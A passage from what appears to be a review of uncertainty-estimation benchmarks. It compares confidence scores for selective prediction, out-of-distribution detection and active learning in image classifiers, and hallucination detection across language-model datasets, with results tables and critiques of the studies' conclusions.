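| CIFAR-100, in-domain | 14.2 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| House numbers, in-domain | 4.02 | 3.70 | 5.21 |
| Wildlife, sub-class shift | 70.6 | 145 | 170 |
| Tissue, sub-class shift | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with CIFAR-10 | 238 | 240 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers | 404 | 410 | 410 |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 48.8 |

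Mahalanobis distance ranked last of nine scores on five of the six in-domain tests and first on seven of the eleven new-class tests. On in-domain wildlife images, its AURC was 188, against 86.1 for MaxProb. The two scores came from separately fine-tuned networks with similar accuracy (70.9% and 72.8%), so accuracy explains little of the gap. Mahalanobis distance ranked the predictions badly, with an AUROC of 67.7% against 86.5% for MaxProb.

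When house numbers were mixed with CIFAR-10 images, Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 48.8 and MaxProb 52.7. This looks like a small gain, but neither score could have gone much lower. The unfamiliar images made up 29% of the test, and all of them counted as errors. In a large test set with error rate $r$, even a perfect ordering has an AURC of about

$$r+(1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

which for $r=0.29$ is 0.047, or 47 on this scale. MaxProb was about 6 points above that limit and Mahalanobis distance about 2, so the distance removed roughly two-thirds of the avoidable part.

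Mahalanobis distance is not always the right choice when unfamiliar images are expected. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it did slightly worse than MaxProb when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 (410 against 404), and it also did worse when the network was trained on CIFAR-100 (470 against 456). It did much worse on wildlife images with unknown species (360 against 267).

Jaeger and colleagues write that the advantage of out-of-distribution methods disappears when the new classes resemble the old ones, with house numbers as the only exception. But in their table, Mahalanobis distance also came first when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were mixed, whichever of the two the network had trained on.

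### Dropout helps one network and hurts another

Whether dropout helps depends on the network. On wildlife images under sub-class shift, it lowered the convolutional network's AURC from 69.5 to 65.9 but raised the transformer's from 70.6 to 145.

The other datasets follow a similar pattern. With convolutional networks, averaging MaxProb over dropout runs beat plain MaxProb on all six in-domain tests and on five of the six tests with sub-class shift or corruption. With the transformer, it beat plain MaxProb on five of the six in-domain tests but on none of the six with shift or corruption. The in-domain results match those for language, where dropout with 30 runs beat MaxProb on all six training sets. But someone who chose dropout for a transformer based on in-domain results would have done worse than MaxProb on the shifted or corrupted images.

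The dropout system did worse on the shifted wildlife images mostly because it was less accurate. It classified 59.7% of them correctly, compared with 74.0% for the system without dropout. At 59.7% accuracy, even a perfect ordering would have an AURC of about 95, which is worse than MaxProb's 70.6. The dropout system's ranking was only slightly worse, with an AUROC of 87.4% against 89.0%.

Differences in training settings may explain part of this. For the wildlife images, the dropout network used three times the learning rate of the MaxProb network, which was trained without dropout. But on CIFAR-100, both systems used the same learning rate and trained with dropout. Averaging over dropout runs still lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 77.0% to 72.6%, so training settings cannot be the whole explanation.

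The choice of network often mattered more than the choice of score. On in-domain CIFAR-100 images, switching from the convolutional network to the transformer cut MaxProb's AURC from 70.2 to 14.2, while keeping the convolutional network and using its best score lowered AURC only to 66.3. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the transformer's gains to its higher accuracy, since its confidence ranking was no better overall. The convolutional network did better on the wildlife images, which were again an exception.

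With the transformer and dropout, disagreement among the dropout runs did no better than their average entropy on any of the eleven new-class tests. In theory, though, disagreement should reveal unfamiliar images, while average entropy should reveal images that are ambiguous in themselves. Malinin and colleagues had seen something like this in their ensemble of 100 networks, where disagreement worked better for recognizing images from another collection.

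### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) includes tabular data and deep ensembles, which FD-Shifts does not. It compares 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets from areas such as finance and healthcare. Earlier comparisons had used at most seven methods and ten datasets.

For each dataset, they trained every applicable method, set its threshold on held-out data, and measured the error rate at seven target coverages between 70% and 99%. Because some datasets are harder than others, they divided each error rate by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class. A relative error of 0.5 means the method has half the error rate of that classifier.

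The best method overall was an ensemble of ten networks that uses the average of their MaxProb values as its confidence. Plain MaxProb was close behind:

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average MaxProb | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| MaxProb | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
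| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

REG trains the classifier on half of the data and uses the other half to learn where the classifier makes mistakes. With more than two classes, its relative error did not fall when it answered fewer inputs, so its confidence score was useless there.

Pugnana and colleagues then ranked the methods. They used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain, and the Nemenyi test to compare each pair of methods. The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but most methods were not significantly worse at the 0.05 level. The paper says in one passage that this leading group has 8 to 14 methods, and in another that it has at least nine besides the ensemble. Nine methods, including REG, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers, did significantly worse than the leaders at least once.

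They conclude that most methods perform equally well once there are enough datasets. The tests don't establish this, because failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. The Nemenyi test also requires larger differences when it compares more methods. With 18 methods and all 44 datasets in a single test, each counted once, two methods must differ by about four places in average rank to be significantly different. They tested the two-class and multi-class datasets separately, so the required difference was even larger.

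Some apparent differences could also disappear if the networks were trained again. The researchers trained on a single split of each dataset and resampled only the test images or rows, 100 times, which does not capture how much the results would change with retraining.

### Other goals bring other winners

In the same study, the best method changed with the goal. Pugnana and colleagues also tested how the image classifiers handle unfamiliar inputs by giving them pictures made of random pixels, all of which a good system should reject. The ten-network ensemble with average MaxProb accepted 35% of them on average. When scored by the entropy of its outputs, the same ensemble accepted 22%, the best result of any method. But this entropy score was among the nine methods that did significantly worse on error rates at least once.

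On TissueMNIST, a set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the random pictures. Only the entropy score and REG rejected them all, although REG had one of the two worst error rates.

The best methods were different again when judged on fairness between classes. On seven two-class datasets where one class is much rarer, most methods rejected the rare class disproportionately. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rare class's share of accepted inputs to less than half its normal share. Only PlugInAUC and AUCross kept the share close to normal. They were designed to preserve a classifier's ability to rank the two classes rather than to minimize errors, and PlugInAUC was significantly worse on error rates at least once. A bank using one of the other methods might send most of its risky loan applicants to human staff, who could come to treat a referral itself as a bad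 sign.

If the user fixes the error rate and asks for the highest coverage, the ensemble no longer does best. With the strictest target, a tenth of the trivial classifier's error rate, a method called SCross accepted 55.8% of inputs on average and the ensemble 48.1%. SCross uses plain MaxProb as its confidence score, so its advantage comes from setting the threshold by cross-validation, which lets it learn from all of the training data.

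### The same networks used for different purposes

The newest large comparison comes from *probly* (November 2026), a software package with a benchmark of 23 methods. For selective prediction, it reports the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged over all rejection rates. This equals one minus AURC, so higher is better. For recognizing unfamiliar images, it reports AUROC. The "far" images below differ greatly from the training data. For ImageNet, they are photographs of plants and animals and close-ups of textures.

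| Method | Abstaining, ImageNet | Far images, ImageNet | Abstaining, CIFAR-10 | Far images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.901 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.935 |
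| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |

The credal wrapper keeps the range of probabilities an ensemble predicts for each class instead of only the average. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over its weights, and the Laplace approximation adds such a distribution to an already trained network. Deep deterministic uncertainty needs only one network and measures how typical an input's internal representation is.

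On ImageNet, the single network had an abstention score of 0.927, and the deep ensemble, the best method, had 0.935. Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network, and two tied with it. On the FD-Shifts scale, the ensemble lowered AURC from about 73 to 65, an 11% reduction and about the same as dropout achieved on in-domain text. Training took about 3 hours for a single network and 25 for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised the abstention score by only 0.004 but cut AURC by more than half, from about 7 to 3.

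For far images on ImageNet, the deep ensemble (AUROC 0.820) and the credal wrapper (0.828) clearly beat the single network (0.779). The Laplace approximation was worse than the single network at abstaining but much better at recognizing these images. The Bayesian network was slightly better than the single network at abstaining and no better at recognizing far images.

The order of the methods also changed between datasets, even for the same purpose. The Bayesian network was better than the single network at abstaining on ImageNet but worse on CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation helped recognize far images on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling lowered the abstaining score on ImageNet from 0.927 to 0.914, although it had improved the ranking for most of the classifiers Galil and colleagues examined.

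Dropout was worse than the single network at abstaining on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 result contradicts FD-Shifts, where dropout lowered AURC on in-domain images from 5.62 to 5.23. The two benchmarks used different networks and computed confidence differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

The uncertainty measure used to turn a method's output into a single number also matters, more for some purposes than for others. *probly* recomputed the scores of nine methods with three measures, leaving the networks unchanged. It describes the measures as nearly interchangeable for abstaining, but its ImageNet results include an exception. A lightweight ensemble whose members share most of their layers was among the worst methods with entropy, with an AURC of 98. With a measure based on the top probability, its AURC was 75, close to the single network's 73.

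The choice of measure made a large difference to how well nearly every method detected unfamiliar images. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to recognize CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar, dropout's AUROC was 83.8% with the entropy-based measure of disagreement and 60.8% with one based on the top class. The second measure is zero whenever all the runs choose the same class, which they usually do even for these images. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) also found the entropy-based measure best for detecting unfamiliar images, but argues that the measure used for abstaining should match the task's loss.

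### Choosing which examples to label

The third purpose in *probly* is active learning, in which a model starts with few labeled examples and chooses which others a person should label next. After each round of labeling, the researchers retrain the model and test it. The score is the average accuracy over all rounds. The two simple baselines are choosing examples at random and margin sampling, which chooses the examples whose two highest class probabilities are closest.

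This experiment includes tables. One, called *letter*, describes handwritten capital letters by numerical features, and the other is a large synthetic dataset, *RandomRBF*.

| Strategy | Letter | RandomRBF | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Single network with label smoothing, margin sampling | 0.971 | 0.893 | 0.819 |
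| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Dropout, total uncertainty | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| DUQ | 0.202 | 0.803 | 0.824 |

DUQ, a distance-based method that uses a single network, did better than margin sampling on CIFAR-10 but failed almost completely on the letters. The deep ensemble had the best result on CIFAR-10, largely because an ensemble is a more accurate classifier. Even when it chose examples at random, it matched a single network with margin sampling. On RandomRBF, though, the ensemble did worse than a single network that chose at random.

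According to the main text, no uncertainty method beats margin sampling on the tabular datasets, and most do not even beat random choice. The appendix results support this only for RandomRBF. On the letters dataset, dropout slightly beat margin sampling, and most methods beat random choice. The letters experiments used 1,000 to 11,000 labels and the RandomRBF experiments used 100 to 1,600, so the results may differ because of the number of labels as much as because of the data.

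*probly* ends by recommending different methods for different users instead of a single best one. It recommends deep ensembles to those who need good results for all three purposes, and deep deterministic uncertainty to those who can use only one network. However, deep deterministic uncertainty did worse than an ordinary network when the unfamiliar images were similar to ImageNet's own classes, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.777.

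### Equal methods or changing winners?

The image studies suggest that the lack of a single best method hardly matters for abstaining on in-domain inputs, because the methods perform about equally well. For most other uses, they suggest that a wrong choice can hurt performance substantially, because each method does better than the others on some tasks and worse on others.

For in-domain inputs, many estimators seem to identify the same mistakes. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, compared five methods on photographs of skin lesions. Across images, the correlations between different methods' uncertainty scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.91, so the methods mostly identified the same cases as hard. The choice of method mattered more for calibration, where deep ensembles were clearly best. The similarity in uncertainty scores fits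 the large leading group that Pugnana and colleagues found, and the small gap between one network and an ensemble on ImageNet. Some methods still do badly on in-domain inputs, such as Mahalanobis distance on the wildlife images, but most of the good ones perform similarly.

The differences between methods are too large to count as ties once the inputs or the purpose change. A transformer with dropout beat MaxProb on in-domain tissue images but had nearly five times its AURC on images from another hospital. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested fourteen methods and compared their rankings across purposes. On most datasets, the ranking for recognizing unfamiliar inputs had little or no correlation with the ranking for active learning. Rankings for near and far unfamiliar inputs agreed, so changing the purpose seems to affect the rankings more than changing how unfamiliar the inputs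 are.

Deep ensembles come closest to being the best method across tasks. They led in both studies that tested them for abstaining, and they recognized unfamiliar images well when the score suited that task. But they used far more computation than the methods they were compared with. Pugnana and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, and the ensembles in *probly* took about eight times as long to train. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods that use equal computation for this reason. The transformer's results on CIFAR-100 suggest that a larger or better-trained single network might use the same computation more effectively, but neither study tested this.

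For tables, it is harder to say which reading is right. Pugnana and colleagues include more tabular datasets than image datasets, but they split their main results into two-class and multi-class problems, not into tables and images. They also tested only neural networks, though they acknowledge that models built from decision trees are the state of the art for tabular data. Their finding that most methods are hard to tell apart may therefore not apply to the models people normally use on tables.

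## How far do method rankings change for language models that write text?

When language models write text, the ranking of confidence estimators changes almost completely from one dataset to another, and usually less when only the model changes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from tests of 46 estimators on four datasets with three models. An estimator that beat another on one dataset had only a slightly better than even chance of beating it on a different dataset.

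### Counting reversals with Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. It looks at every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Suppose four estimators rank W, X, Y, Z on one dataset and X, W, Y, Z on another. Of the six pairs of estimators, five keep the same order and one (W and X) is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

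The share of pairs of estimators that keep their order is $(1+\tau)/2$. A τ of 0.10 means 55% of pairs keep their order, and a τ of 0.71 means about 86% do. Of the 46 estimators, 45 ran on all four datasets, and these 45 form 990 pairs. At a τ of 0.10, about 445 of those pairs reverse.

A reversal between two nearly tied estimators counts as much as a reversal between a good one and a useless one. Many of the 46 estimators are variants of one another, so some reversals have no practical importance.

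### Four datasets and three small models

Agnimo and colleagues wanted to know whether uncertainty reveals hallucination, meaning text that the relevant evidence does not support. Each of their datasets defines this differently:

- RAGTruth contains summaries, answers and descriptions that a model wrote from a supplied document or data. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicts or does not support, and one such passage makes the whole response an error.
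- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions about Wikipedia articles without showing the article.
- LongWiki asks for long answers about Wikipedia topics. Its score combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports with the number of supported claims, measured against a quota of 32. A score below 0.5 counts as an error.
- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented things. The model is right if it rejects the premise and wrong if it plays along.

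A larger language model judged the answers on the last three datasets, and using a different judge produced nearly the same method rankings. The researchers tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat because RAGTruth has annotated responses only from certain models, and these were the small ones with public weights.

Several of the estimators need a short explanation. Claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, tries to ignore doubts about wording. At each token $t$, it takes the ten likeliest alternatives and uses a second model to sort them into those that agree in meaning with the chosen token ($E_t$) and those that contradict it ($C_t$). It then computes

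$$\text{CCP}_t=\frac{\sum_{a\in E_t}p(a)}{\sum_{a\in E_t\cup C_t}p(a)}$$

and multiplies the results over all tokens. If the model hesitates between "big" and "large", confidence should stay high. If it hesitates between 1912 and 1921, confidence should fall.

DegMat (short for degree matrix) samples ten answers, measures the similarity of every pair and reports the average dissimilarity. One version treats two answers as similar when one implies the other, and another when they do not contradict each other. EigVal uses the same similarities to roughly count the distinct meanings, and Eccentricity uses them to measure how spread out the answers are. Semantic density measures how closely the sampled answers agree with the one being scored, giving more weight to probable samples. AttentionScore uses the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones.

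### The dataset matters more than the model

Agnimo and colleagues ranked the estimators by AUROC, separately for each of the 12 combinations of dataset and model.

| Held fixed | Changed | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dataset | 0.09 to 0.13 | about 55% to 57% |
| LongWiki | Model | 0.71 | 86% |
| PreciseWikiQA | Model | 0.66 | 83% |
| RAGTruth | Model | 0.34 | 67% |
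| NonExistentRefusal | Model | 0.30 | 65% |

Testing on a different dataset was therefore almost useless for choosing an estimator, even with the same model. Testing on the same dataset with another model was useful for LongWiki and PreciseWikiQA, but much less so for the other two datasets.

The next table gives the average AUROC over the three models. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the estimator tends to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than to right ones.

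| Estimator | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CCP | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic density | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| DegMat, implication | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| DegMat, contradiction | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
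| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Output length | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

AttentionScore was the best estimator on RAGTruth but worse than guessing on LongWiki. Semantic density and the implication version of DegMat led on short factual questions but did worse than guessing on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal. On LongWiki, the contradiction version of DegMat shared the lead with two similar methods. CCP led on NonExistentRefusal.

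These reversals involve large differences between methods, not near ties. With Mistral on PreciseWikiQA, the implication version of DegMat had an AUROC of 0.80 and sequence probability had 0.76. On RAGTruth, sequence probability again had 0.76, but DegMat had only 0.29. A system that used DegMat to decide when to abstain on RAGTruth would have tended to withhold better responses than the ones it gave.

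For each combination of dataset and model, ranking the estimators by PRR gave nearly the same order as ranking them by AUROC, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. The choice of AUROC therefore doesn't explain the reversals either.

CCP came closest to a safe choice, scoring above 0.6 on every dataset and averaging 0.67 over all four, against 0.65 for sequence probability. But on RAGTruth it scored 0.76 with Mistral and 0.58 with Llama-2-13B. Agnimo and colleagues also recommend CocoaMSP, which combines sequence probability with how much the sampled answers differ in meaning from the main one. These three estimators rank responses similarly (correlations of at least 0.78), so choosing among them matters less than it might seem. Sequence probability takes the least compute, since it needs neither samples nor a second model.

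The best estimator for each combination was as follows. SentenceSAR combines the probability of each sampled answer with the probabilities of similar samples.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Sequence probability and CCP, 0.76 | AttentionScore, 0.65 | AttentionScore, 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA | EigVal, implication, 0.81 | CocoaMSP, 0.75 | Semantic density, 0.75 |
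| LongWiki | Eccentricity, contradiction, 0.62 | DegMat, contradiction, and others, 0.65 | DegMat, contradiction, and others, 0.68 |
| NonExistentRefusal | SentenceSAR, 0.72 | SentenceSAR and CCP, 0.64 | AttentionScore, 0.87 |

Changing the dataset here also changes the task, the definition of an error, who labeled the answers and how the text was produced. For RAGTruth, the researchers recovered the token probabilities by feeding existing responses back through the model that had written them, rather than generating new ones. So the low τ shows that a ranking does not carry over to a new setting, but it does not show which of these differences caused the rankings to differ.

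The small models also make the evidence less certain. Llama-2-7B got 93% of the PreciseWikiQA questions it attempted wrong, and it rejected the false premise in only 72 of 2,000 NonExistentRefusal questions. With only 72 right answers, the AUROC is imprecise, which may partly explain why rankings agreed least between models on NonExistentRefusal. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten also wouldn't be useful with any confidence estimator.

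### The estimators at the bottom

Which estimators ranked worst varied less than which ranked best. Mahalanobis distance and its variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, were each among the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations. Robust density estimation, another distance-based method, was among them in seven. PMI and conditional PMI, which compare an answer's probability with and without the question, were also often near the bottom. Agnimo and colleagues advise against using any of these methods without first testing them on the target data. Vazhentsev and colleagues had reported the best results on most of their classification datasets with a version of Mahalanobis distance, but that success did not carry over to these text-writing tasks.

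The method that ranks worst can still be informative if its AUROC is far below 0.5. On RAGTruth, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.27. Reversing its sign, so that the most typical responses were trusted least, would have given 0.73, better than AttentionScore. On NonExistentRefusal, the reversed score would have beaten every estimator in the table of winners with Mistral (0.74) and Llama-2-7B (0.82), but with Llama-2-13B it would have been worse than guessing (0.40). Knowing which sign to use requires labeled answers from the same model and dataset.

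### Output length as a rival

Agnimo and colleagues included response length in tokens as a baseline. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-13B, length had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any estimator. AttentionScore was next at 0.69, followed by a version of P(True) that asks the model ten times whether its answer is true (0.67). On NonExistentRefusal with the same model, length and AttentionScore tied at 0.87.

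A longer response has more room for an unsupported passage, and a single such passage makes the whole response an error in RAGTruth. Among Llama-2-13B's responses, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, where lengths are similar, token count predicted hallucinations little better than guessing (average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57).

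The same check, which splits responses into fifths by length, shows how much some estimators depended on length. With Mistral, sequence probability and CCP still worked within every fifth, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75. With both Llama models, their AUROCs were near or below 0.5, which suggests that most of sequence probability's overall AUROC of 0.63 with Llama-2-13B came from length. AttentionScore sums contributions from all tokens and also correlates with length (0.61). Its AUROC within the fifths for Llama-2-13B ranged from 0.50 for the shortest responses to 0.77 for the longest, so length cannot explain all of its success.

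RAGTruth's annotations also distinguish passages that contradict the source from passages that the source just doesn't support. When the researchers counted only one kind as an error, the ranking of estimators was similar whichever kind they used, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.93. But when they graded each response by the share of its text that the annotators had marked, and ranked the estimators by PRR, the correlations were negative (−0.12 to −0.56). The ranking can therefore change even when the dataset, model and responses stay the same.

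### Short answers, mathematics and multiple choice

The LM-Polygraph benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues covers eleven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarization and checking individual claims. For question answering, it uses CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), TriviaQA (general knowledge), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects) and GSM8K (school math word problems). The main tests used Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B v0.2, neither of which was trained to follow instructions.

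The table shows PRR over rejection rates up to 50%, with Stable LM's score before the slash and Mistral's after it. SAR extends SentenceSAR by giving more weight to the tokens that matter most for an answer's meaning. HUQ-MD combines token probabilities with Mahalanobis distance.

| Estimator | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.35 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
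| CCP | 0.21 / 0.29 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.48 |
| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
| HUQ-MD | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| DegMat, implication | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
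| Mahalanobis distance | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| P(True) | −0.01 / −0.06 | 0.13 / −0.12 | −0.29 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.03 / −0.03 |

For each model, the top four methods have nearly equal average scores, but their scores on individual tasks differ more. DegMat was best or tied for best on CoQA and TriviaQA with both models, but far behind on GSM8K. With Mistral, CCP was best on both MMLU and GSM8K. With Stable LM, sequence probability was best on MMLU and HUQ-MD was best on GSM8K. A user who chose SAR for its good average would have had a PRR of 0.33 on MMLU with Stable LM, compared with 0.52 for the simplest estimator.

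Mahalanobis distance was no better than random rejection on three of the datasets, but it worked moderately well on mathematics. P(True) was close to random in most cases.

Vashurin and colleagues also tested estimators that need only the generated text, on CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU. They used the instruction-trained versions of the two models and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. With GPT-4o-mini, Eccentricity had a PRR of 0.36 on CoQA and 0.60 on TriviaQA, while the best form of stated confidence had 0.28 and 0.55. On MMLU, stated confidence did better than the best agreement method, with a PRR of 0.44 against 0.32, when the model gave several guesses and then, in a second turn, a probability for each. With Stable LM, stated confidence tied with agreement on MMLU (0.23 each) and did much worse on TriviaQA (0.42 against 0.58).

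### Longer texts and single claims

Vashurin and colleagues pooled all the question-answering, translation and summarization results and sorted them by output length. The best method changed as outputs got longer. These PRR values are averages over Stable LM and Mistral.

| Output length in characters | Sequence probability | CCP | SAR | DegMat, implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
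| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

They recommend token probabilities for short answers and agreement among samples for long ones. The table supports this for their datasets, but length and task are hard to separate because multiple-choice answers are always shorter than summaries. The advice fails on RAGTruth, where responses are long (194 tokens on average) but sequence probability did much better than DegMat, which measures agreement among samples.

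Even two versions of the same method, DegMat, rank differently in different tests. For the longest outputs in LM-Polygraph, the implication version had a PRR of 0.63 and the contradiction version 0.20. On LongWiki, the contradiction version did better with all three models.

Vashurin and colleagues tested translation from French and German into English. The best method depended on both the model and the measure of quality. Under COMET, a measure designed for translation, SAR ranked first on both language pairs for Stable LM, while simple token-probability methods led for Mistral. Under AlignScore, which checks whether one text supports another, agreement methods led, with DegMat first for Stable LM and second for Mistral.

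The results were clearer for summarization. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, methods based on several samples ranked highest for both models. Most token-probability methods had a PRR near or below zero, so using them to decide when to abstain was no better than abstaining at random. Conditional PMI was the exception, and came out far ahead when quality was measured with ROUGE-L, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. Vashurin and colleagues suspect this reflects a weakness of ROUGE-L.

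Claim checking asks which statements within a longer text are false. The researchers had models write biographies, split them into claims and used GPT-4 to label each claim as supported or not. They scored the estimators by AUROC rather than PRR:

| Language and model | CCP | Sequence probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
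| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

CCP ranked first or tied for first every time, the most consistent result in the benchmark. However, it was compared with only five other methods. The benchmark excluded methods that compare sampled texts, because a second biography may not contain the claim in question. CCP was also designed for this purpose by a group that included several of the benchmark's authors, so its good results in the tests by Agnimo and colleagues are useful independent support.

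### Code and written reasoning

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, June 2026) compares 21 methods on newer models and adds programming. It uses TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The five models come from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and DeepSeek-V3, and each was tested both with and without writing out its reasoning. The paper scores the methods on seven measures covering ranking, calibration and coverage.

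Ou and colleagues conclude that how well a method works depends on the type of task and on whether the model writes out its reasoning. They also rate DegMat and EigVal best overall.

The choice of datasets may have favored the winners. TriviaQA was also one of DegMat's best datasets in LM-Polygraph, and none of the three datasets tests whether a model stays faithful to a supplied document or rejects a false premise, the two settings in which Agnimo and colleagues found DegMat worse than guessing. But DegMat was well behind CCP on GSM8K in LM-Polygraph, so the newer comparison does not simply repeat the older results.

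Ou and colleagues also found that larger models have lower uncertainty scores under every method they tested on models with accessible internals. A threshold set on a small model would therefore let through more answers from a larger one, although lower scores alone don't make a method better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Stated confidence in larger models

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind of estimator, stated confidence, across twelve models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok-3, Grok-3 Mini, GPT-4o, two versions of GPT-oss, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and three sizes of Mistral. The tasks are SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (2024 and 2025 problems from an American mathematics competition).

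The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) measures how useful a stated confidence is for deciding when to abstain. Hypothetical users tolerate different amounts of risk, and a user with threshold $t$ accepts an answer when the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 1 point at $t=0.5$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. Under this scoring, accepting an answer does at least as well on average as abstaining exactly when the answer's true chance of being right is at least $t$.

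BAS averages the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Only users with $t\le s$ accept the answer, so a right answer earns $s$ on average, and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^s\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s).$$

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points if its stated confidence is 0.5, 1.40 points at 0.9, and 3.62 points at 0.99. A model that always reported zero confidence would have a BAS of 0, so a negative BAS means that, averaged over these users, following the model's stated confidence is worse than never using the model.

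On SimpleQA, all twelve models had a negative BAS, and their calibration errors ranged from 49% to 84%. On MedQA, the larger models had a positive BAS and almost no calibration error. The models differed most on AIME, where GPT-oss solved 75% of the problems and had a BAS of 0.57, while GPT-4o solved 11.7% and had a BAS of −5.06. A model with GPT-4o's accuracy that reported 99.9% confidence in every answer would have about the same BAS (−5.10).

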